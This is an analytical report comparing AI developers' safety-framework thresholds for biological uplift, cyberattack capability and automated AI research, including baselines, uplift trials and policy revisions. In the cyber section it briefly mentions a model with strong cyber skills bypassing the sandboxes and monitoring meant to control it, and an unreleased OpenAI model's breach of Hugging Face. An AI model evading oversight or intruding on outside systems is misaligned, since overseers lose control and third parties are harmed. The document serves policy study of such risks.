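The wording of a threshold matters less if a company applies it cautiously. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, even without direct evidence that they had, so its High threshold can apply to a model that only might enable novices.

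OpenAI begins with tests that can be run often and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI also consults experts and uses more expensive outside evaluations. It gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category. OpenAI could therefore find it harder to catch a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

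Anthropic originally relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms. It now leaves the choice of evidence open. This flexibility suits the new upper threshold, since no single test score could establish that a model can replace a leading specialist throughout a long project, but it also makes the decision harder for an outsider to reproduce.

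Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" based on threat scenarios, and may add outside evaluations and information gathered after release. This evidence can show whether a model improves someone's performance in a scenario, but the company must still judge how much harm would follow. Two companies could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

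## What is a model's uplift measured against?

A model's uplift depends on what people could do without it, and developers define that baseline differently. OpenAI assumes the tools of 2021, Anthropic refers to the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI. A company that compared its new model with its rivals' current ones would probably find much less uplift than it would using any of these baselines. Most trials with human participants compare using a model with using today's internet, which closely matches only Google DeepMind's baseline, and nearly all of these trials have been small.

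### Differences and ratios

If the chance of success is p₁ with a model and p₀ without it, uplift can be expressed as the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. If a model raises the chance of success from 4% to 20%, the difference is 16 percentage points and the ratio is 5.

The two measures can rank models differently. A tenfold increase adds few percentage points if success was extremely unlikely to begin with, whereas a rise from 40% to 60% adds 20 points but is only a 1.5-fold increase. Ratios also have a ceiling, since people who already succeed a quarter of the time can't become more than four times as likely to succeed. Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" don't specify which measure a company means.

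On either measure, a higher p₀ means less uplift. The formula for added harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also includes any change AI makes to the number of attempts, so a model that encouraged more people to try would add harm even if it improved nobody's chances of success.

### The baselines developers use

OpenAI's baseline of tools "available in 2021" (version 2, April 2025) excludes the chatbots most people know, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI states no baseline for its two cyber thresholds.

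In version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), Anthropic compared an attacker who had full access to the model with one who had "2023-level online resources". It assumed that both had funding, up to a year to work and no specialist expertise at the start. It is unclear whether "online resources" includes AI, since ChatGPT and several competitors were available online in 2023. The baseline in Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons (version 3.4, July 2026) clearly does include some AI, because it refers to "the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for non-novel weapons no longer has a stated baseline.

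Google DeepMind uses "a baseline without generative AI" for all its misuse thresholds, including those for cyberattack and manipulation (version 3.1, April 2026). This baseline is not fixed to a date, so it rises as ordinary websites improve and laboratory equipment gets cheaper, but it never includes a chatbot.

Meta's 2025 framework implies a comparison with rivals' models. Its critical level applied to a model that uniquely enabled a threat scenario, and a model can't do that if a rival's model already makes the scenario possible. xAI's limit on answers to dangerous questions needs no baseline. Thresholds for AI research mostly use the past pace of AI progress as their baseline.

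The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose a novice with a new model would succeed at some dangerous task 20% of the time.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline tools | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 16 points | 5 |
| AI models of 2023 | 8% | 12 points | 2.5 |
| Rivals' current models | 16% | 4 points | 1.25 |

A company that strengthened its safeguards whenever a model doubled the chance of success would act under the first two baselines but not the third. A company that required a larger increase might act only under the first. For one trial in 2025, Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. By those cut-offs, the invented model would create significant additional risk compared with the tools of 2021, but its risk would be acceptable compared with the AI of 2023.

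### Frozen and moving baselines

A frozen baseline stays at a fixed date, while a moving one rises as better tools become available. The main argument for freezing the baseline is that small increases compound. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a quarter over the best earlier model, no single release doubles the risk, but after eight releases a novice who began at 4% would succeed about 24% of the time.

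Anthropic said it chose its 2023 baseline because it wanted to know how much risk current models were creating, which required a comparison with the world before them. In May 2025, it also warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in a biology test that compared Claude Opus 4 with an earlier Claude model. The two models scored similarly, but Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence that the new model was safe, because models can cross a threshold gradually without anyone noticing.

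The argument for a moving baseline is that a company can prevent only the risk it adds. In the invented example, withholding the new model would still leave novices with a 16% chance of success, so it would prevent 4 points of risk, not 16. A frozen baseline also becomes less informative over time, because once every capable model far exceeds the tools of 2021, comparing models with those tools can't show which are the most dangerous.

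Defenders of a frozen baseline can answer that AI companies are responsible for the 16%. If every company measures its model against the others', each can truthfully report a small increase while together they take novices from 4% to 20%. And if every new model exceeds the threshold, every new model may need the safeguards. A company that wants to distinguish between these models can add a higher threshold.

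A moving baseline can also overstate the help available to attackers. A rival's model might be able to raise their chances to 16% but refuse nearly all requests to do so. The baseline should count only the help attackers can actually get, which is greater from an open-weight model than from a well-guarded service. The rival might also improve its safeguards after the company that relied on the comparison has released its own model.

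Freezing everything at one date creates a different problem, because technologies other than AI also change. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized laboratory kits, which make biological work easier with or without a chatbot. If such changes alone had raised a novice's chances from 4% to 6%, a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute those 2 percentage points to the model. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids this error and still counts everything that generative AI has contributed.

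A frozen or AI-free baseline is suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, while a moving baseline helps to estimate how much risk a particular release would add. Google DeepMind combines them in roughly this way, considering other companies' models only when it judges the remaining risk. This keeps the total risk on record even if the company concludes that its own contribution is small.

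### Trials on paper

Researchers can estimate p₀ and p₁ by giving similar people the same task, with and without a model. In most such trials, participants wrote a plan. In an early one, run in 2023 and published by RAND in 2024, teams planned biological attacks. Plans made with language models did not differ significantly from plans made with only the internet, as Anthropic later noted.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* had a similar result. Compared with participants who had only the internet, experts with a language model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant.

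These early results suggest that the models of that period added little to what people could do with an internet search. If so, a baseline that includes 2023's AI may be close to one without any AI. However, the trials could easily have missed a modest effect.

By mid-2025, few developers were publishing such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and credits only Anthropic with one, its trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had "basic internet resources", and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

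The internet group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Opus 4's ratio was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company thought it too close to that figure to rule out danger. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

That caution was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the internet group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The ratio also depends on the baseline, and was only 1.5 when Opus 4 was compared with Sonnet 4 instead of the internet.

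Anthropic's upper cut-off, a ratio of 5, was also flawed because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. A score of 80% would have been possible, but if the term meant a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached that either, because the largest possible gain was 75.

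Anthropic described its baseline as the tools available in 2023, but the control group used the internet of 2025. That gave them two more years of web pages, and perhaps the AI summaries that search engines had begun to show. But they apparently had no chatbot, though chatbots were publicly available in 2023. It's hard to tell whether these differences made the measured uplift too high or too low.

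### From uplift to fixed standards

Anthropic's later trials rely less on comparison with people working without a model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would stop the procedure from working.

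The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. The 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In an earlier round, people who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so Opus 4.6 appeared to be less helpful than Opus 4.5. That may be due to chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over an extra day.

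Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. This standard doesn't depend on the score of the control group, biologists with only the internet. If they had also averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, the model could have met the standard without helping anyone.

In a second trial, 10 biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and Anthropic reported no control group. A result counted as notable only if it could be distinguished from those of earlier models, so this test had a moving baseline. Anthropic, however, described its baseline for weapons tests in general as the tools of 2023.

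By September 2026, Anthropic relied on expert judgment for much of the comparison. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, so the measured uplift depended heavily on who was judging.

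Anthropic also ran an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Three teams of general biologists and two teams with plant-disease specialists took part, all with access to AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The only evidence of what people could have done without a model was the participants' own opinion, and seven of the nine said the task would have been impossible without one.

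This exercise suits Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, so the relevant comparison is with a person rather than a search engine. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but was still below that threshold.

### Trials in a laboratory

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some using Claude and others using only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but the procedures were basic and both groups did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to improve the results.

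Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

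Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). On this measure, AI provided no uplift. But the AI group did better on most individual tasks. In growing human cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

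After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, but the cut-off applied to scores for a written plan and doesn't transfer directly to success at a laboratory task.

The trial can't rule out substantial uplift, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence about the obstacles novices face. Models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

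Current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so the estimate of 1.4 may be far too low for them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. The trial gave participants 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed up to a year. Half the participants studied biological subjects, so they were closer to OpenAI's novice, who has a relevant background, than to a software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory.

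### Do the control groups match the thresholds?

Hong and colleagues blocked all the AI tools they knew of, including the summaries that search engines generate. Their control group is therefore close to Google DeepMind's baseline, more clearly so than Anthropic's internet-only groups are. Their control group matches the other baselines less well. Four people in it admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

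| Baseline | Developer | Nearest control group | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI | Internet without AI | Four more years of web pages and videos |
| "2023-level online resources" | Anthropic, March 2025 | Internet only | May exclude chatbots that were online in 2023 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | None | No control group used a 2023 model |
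| No generative AI | Google DeepMind | Internet without AI | Little, apart from AI-written text on ordinary websites |
| Rivals' current models | Implied by Meta, February 2025 | None | Anthropic compared its models only with its own earlier ones |

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice" and was meant to clarify the threshold. OpenAI's baseline is also hard to test against, since nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. OpenAI also concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments of High capability rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon.

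A single trial could cover most of these baselines with four groups: one with the internet alone, one with a 2023 model, one with the best rival model and one with the new model. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group and still had too few, so four groups would need well over 300 people. That would be expensive, and developers would probably have released newer models before the trial ended.

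## Do the thresholds for cyberattack agree?

Developers' cyber thresholds agree less than their biological ones. Most developers worry both about models that let less skilled people carry out serious attacks and about models that can attack well-defended systems by themselves, but they set their thresholds at different levels. A model that OpenAI rates High could be Critical at Microsoft and still fall below Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests its models for cyber abilities and blocks many dangerous uses.

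### Where each developer draws the line

OpenAI's framework (version 2, April 2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It would qualify by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice.

Critical requires much more. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

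Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording doesn't specify an attacker, target or task. The framework has no Tracked Capability Level for cyber, so it has no separate threshold for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

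The table paraphrases the February 2025 frameworks of three other developers. The wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which treated it as current in January 2026. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What puts a model over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work | "Material uplift" that lets this person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
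| Meta | Not specified | Any of three scenarios: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, or widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Microsoft: High | People with low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft: Critical | People with low skill, or well-resourced experts | Meaningful uplift in exploiting major flaws (low skill), or new and effective strategies against hardened targets (experts) |

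xAI, which dropped its specific thresholds in August 2025, has no comparable entry.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees an "emerging consensus" around fully automated attacks and help for non-experts. This fairly describes what worries these companies, but it is weaker evidence that their thresholds match, because the forum compared only thresholds on which it thought there was consensus. The forum also concedes that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or as state-of-the-art security in a target.

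The differences matter most where two companies use the same word, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with "Critical". OpenAI's Critical threshold is far higher than Microsoft's. A model that automated the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws would be High at OpenAI, but it would probably also give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, which would make it Critical at Microsoft.

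Meta's 2025 framework could also have led to a stricter response than OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of its scenarios, and would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards one. Meta would therefore have stopped work on the first model that could break into a well-protected corporate network by itself, whereas OpenAI could treat the same model as High and release it with adequate safeguards.

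Amazon measures uplift against "other publicly available research or tools". If these include rivals' models, the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability makes it harder for later models to cross Amazon's threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also differ over models used only internally. At its High cyber threshold, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use. It does not require this for biology. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring it relies on to control every other risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires deployment safeguards only for external release, and its separate thresholds for misalignment and AI research cover internal risks. The breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model suggests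 that cyber thresholds should consider internal use too.

### Capability, uplift and expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do. Amazon's and Microsoft's depend mostly on how much the model helps a particular kind of person, and Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm is likely to follow. Outside comparisons disagree about how to classify Google DeepMind's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls it capability-based, whereas *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls it outcome-based. The second label fits better, because applying the threshold requires estimating harm.

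An invented example shows how one model could meet OpenAI's High threshold and not Google DeepMind's. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on well-defended companies, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. A new model automates the whole operation, so attempts rise to 3,000 and the success rate to 4%. The added damage each year is:

(3,000 × 0.04 − 1,000 × 0.02) × $10 million = $1 billion

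The model reaches OpenAI's High threshold because it automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind must decide whether an extra $1 billion in losses, spread over 100 more successful attacks, is severe. It could reasonably decide that it isn't, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's annual losses from cybercrime, and $1 billion is only 0.2% of that. But $1 billion is 6% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024.

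If each successful attack instead shut down essential infrastructure and did $1 billion of damage, the same model would add $100 billion of damage a year. OpenAI's answer would not change, but Google DeepMind's probably would.

A model can also be excellent at one stage of an attack without making the whole attack much more likely to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies together the chances of success at each stage. If an attack had five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that made one stage certain to succeed would raise that only to about 6%. OpenAI could still rate the model High if that stage was finding and exploiting flaws.

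Conversely, models might make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns. Google DeepMind could count the resulting harm toward its threshold at once. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its wording ("including by automating") makes automation only one way of removing a bottleneck, but both of its examples involve automation.

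OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 narrows this gap slightly. The second of its three cyber tiers repeats most of the wording of OpenAI's High threshold but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Like Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds, it therefore specifies whom the model helps. The third tier is almost identical to the Critical threshold.

### Anthropic's missing threshold

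In version 2.2 of its policy (May 2025), Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate. It was concerned about models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but it did not yet know where to set a threshold or which safeguards to require. It thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It planned to set a threshold in a later version.

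The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless listed this wording among its members' capability thresholds on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped cyber operations altogether. Version 3.4 (July 2026) has thresholds for non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber.

Anthropic did not explain the removal in the policy itself. GovAI suggested that the company may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That would fit the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which few cyberattacks would meet.

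Anthropic's proposals for legislation make this explanation less convincing. *Policy on the AI Exponential* names cyber as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that the law should address. The company's proposed legal framework from June 2026 also lists offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore wants the law to make large developers test for a risk that its own policy doesn't require it to assess. It isn't strictly contradicting itself, because a law can define catastrophe more broadly than a company's policy does.

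Anthropic does have cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53. That law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence and includes a "tiered system" for judging models' abilities. Its announcement doesn't define the cyber tiers, so readers can't tell from it whether they resemble OpenAI's. The claim in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic has no cyber threshold is therefore true only of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

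Anthropic also tests and restricts cyber abilities in practice. The Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic's published documents about its models cite at least three public cyber benchmarks. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups by how dangerous they are. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the model's safeguards are meant to block prohibited uses and the riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders, while allowing many defensive tasks.

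### Why cyber is harder than biology

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. A threshold based on skill in finding flaws will therefore also apply to models that could make software safer, and strict safeguards could deprive defenders of those models' help.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat biology differently for this reason. In 2025, Anthropic saw "no clear reason" to expect defences against biological and similar weapons to improve enough to offset the danger. Google DeepMind stresses that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. For cyber, it accepts that powerful states might want to steal a model, but recommends the same security level as for biology because automated defence could limit the damage.

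The targets of cyberattacks also change. A system that is well protected in 2025 may be poorly protected two years later, and a flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Meta's zero-day scenario accounts for patching by requiring a model to exploit flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". If defenders became much faster, an unchanged model could fall back below the threshold.

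Cyber thresholds cover a wider range of harm than biological ones. Meta's three scenarios include both scams and attacks on corporate networks, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns catastrophes such as hacks of military or industrial systems. Fraud can cause enormous losses through many small crimes. A threshold for single disasters misses these losses, but one based on total losses could treat a wave of petty fraud like an attack on a power grid.

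The effect of a cyber ability also depends heavily on who can use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies expected harm by an access factor, which is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access and potentially more than 1 for open weights. The values are the researchers' assumptions, but the idea is sound, because a model is far less dangerous when only a few security companies can use it than when anyone can download it. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release after deciding whether a model crosses the threshold, so restricting access can make a release acceptable without changing the model's level.

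Developers don't share many tests either. The Frontier Model Forum found nine public benchmarks in its members' publications, but only two appeared in more than one company's. One of the two, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary software engineering. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that even companies with identical thresholds might reach different decisions because they ran different tests.

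### Are safeguards enough without a threshold?

Anthropic's approach is defensible because a filter can block an attack and still allow a repair, whereas a threshold applies to the whole model. If the safeguards are already in place, it may matter little that no threshold triggered them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that people would probably notice small-scale cyber misuse before large-scale misuse occurred, and the developer could then withdraw the model.

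That doesn't work for open-weight models. Small crimes also might not provide any warning that one skilled group is preparing a major attack with a zero-day. OpenAI considers such new methods the most serious threat because they are unpredictable.

Without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell when safeguards are due. Anthropic could weaken its cyber filters without breaking any cyber-specific rule in version 3.4 of its policy. The policy requires regular Risk Reports, but they need not cover cyber threats. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but this requirement covers only risks from weapons, misalignment and automated research, so a leap in cyber ability alone need not trigger it. The compliance framework may fill part of this gap, depending on how Anthropic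 defines its tiers.

A written threshold lets outsiders check a developer's response against it, as the case of OpenAI's Astra shows. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. By 18 August, OpenAI was still running some Astra training under its strictest controls, and it had not explained whether those controls were the required standard. Critics could question this only because the rule was public. But a public rule can still change, and OpenAI has decided to rewrite the framework.

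METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a tier for models that can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR offers this as an illustration, not necessarily as its own recommendation. Independent testers with access to the model could check this threshold more easily than any now in use, though success on such challenges doesn't prove that a model could defeat real defenders.

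A fixed score could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate on one kind of security challenge rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High.

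## Do the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research agree?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI R&D acceleration, which is faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing research and engineering. The thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's is a doubling in the rate of progress, OpenAI's upper threshold is a fivefold increase that lasts for several months, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected.

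Faster AI research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic is concerned that it could make every other threat develop very quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that defences might not keep up with new models, and that people might understand those models less well. Nobody can yet estimate how many deaths or how much financial damage faster research would lead to, so companies base their thresholds on the speed itself or on the abilities that would produce it.

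### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

The table separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold each contain both kinds of test, and meeting either kind is enough to reach the threshold.

| Threshold | Version | Test of ability | Test of speed | Baseline for speed or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it |
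| OpenAI: High | 2, April 2025 | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | None | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical | 2, April 2025 | A superhuman research agent | A generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: lower level | 3.0, September 2025 | None | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through use of the model | Historical rates, with no dates |
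| Google DeepMind: higher level | 3.0, September 2025 | Full automation of any Google team that works on AI algorithms, at about the same cost | None | None |

Google DeepMind kept the test for its lower level in version 3.1 (April 2026).

The tests of ability look similar but treat cost differently. Models that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at three times the price would meet Anthropic's test. Google DeepMind's test requires comparable cost, and three times the price would probably be too high. OpenAI doesn't mention cost, but it requires an agent that is better than human researchers, while Anthropic requires only that models could replace them.

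The speed tests differ in how much speed they require and in when they can apply. Google DeepMind's lower level applies only after someone has used the model and progress has sped up. OpenAI's requires several months of very fast progress. Anthropic's can apply earlier, because it applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. That matters because a company can measure faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

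OpenAI's High threshold, by contrast, measures how much a model helps researchers, not how much faster AI improves as a result. The two are easy to confuse, and Anthropic had to rewrite its own threshold partly because readers could not tell which one it measured.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

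AI researchers can improve algorithms much more easily than they can build data centres. In a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace of overall progress means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient that year. That normally takes three years, so researchers must triple the speed of algorithmic progress.

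Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, speed rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, allows for some uncertainty and estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour.

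Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. So Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times for a company that has already kept up the faster pace for several months. Anthropic staff informally reported gains of about twelve times from the company's internal models. The similarity is suggestive, but Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

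In the same model, doubling productivity would make overall progress only about a fifth faster. Twice the labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. With computing power growing as before, overall progress would be (1 + 1.41) ÷ 2 = 1.21 times as fast.

On this basis, if one good assistant roughly doubles what a researcher can do, a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold while AI progress speeds up by only about 20%. On these assumptions, High is far below Anthropic's threshold. The assumptions are rough, since an AI assistant, unlike a human one, can work all night, but they would have to be very wrong to close the gap between twice the labour and ten times the labour.

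### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper level covered models that could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and efficiency.

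On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold. A separate threshold for misaligned AI systems now covers the danger of sabotage. The remaining threshold for AI research is far higher, since replacing an entire research staff is much harder than automating its most junior work. In the current policy, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, and it had such a threshold until February.

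Under version 3.0, AI met the speed test if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI's abilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic said it meant the rate at which abilities improve, and called the change a clarification. By Cotra's reasoning, researchers might need ten times their normal output to meet the clarified test, rather than the doubling required under the other reading.

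Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also dropped the years 2018 to 2024 and compared progress with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The new problem is that a company can meet this test without progressing any faster than before. Suppose a company's models used to gain 16 points a year on some index. A chip shortage would now have cut this to 8, but help from AI keeps it at 16. The company meets the test because progress is double what it would be without AI.

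Anthropic decided that such a case shouldn't count, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect acceleration later. It added a further baseline in version 3.4, on 8 July. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, the company would have to reach 32 points a year.

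The same revision requires Anthropic to make a stronger forecast. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Anthropic said that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that it has found this hard to define.

Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet, at a time when Anthropic was getting close to it. But the reasoning behind the new baseline is sound, and Anthropic gave it in full, which it did not do in May for its threshold on novel weapons.

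### Are a doubling and a fivefold speed-up equivalent?

OpenAI's speed test requires much faster progress than Anthropic's, but for a shorter time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that the two tests can still be equivalent, because each company could have made the same amount of extra progress by the time it met its own test.

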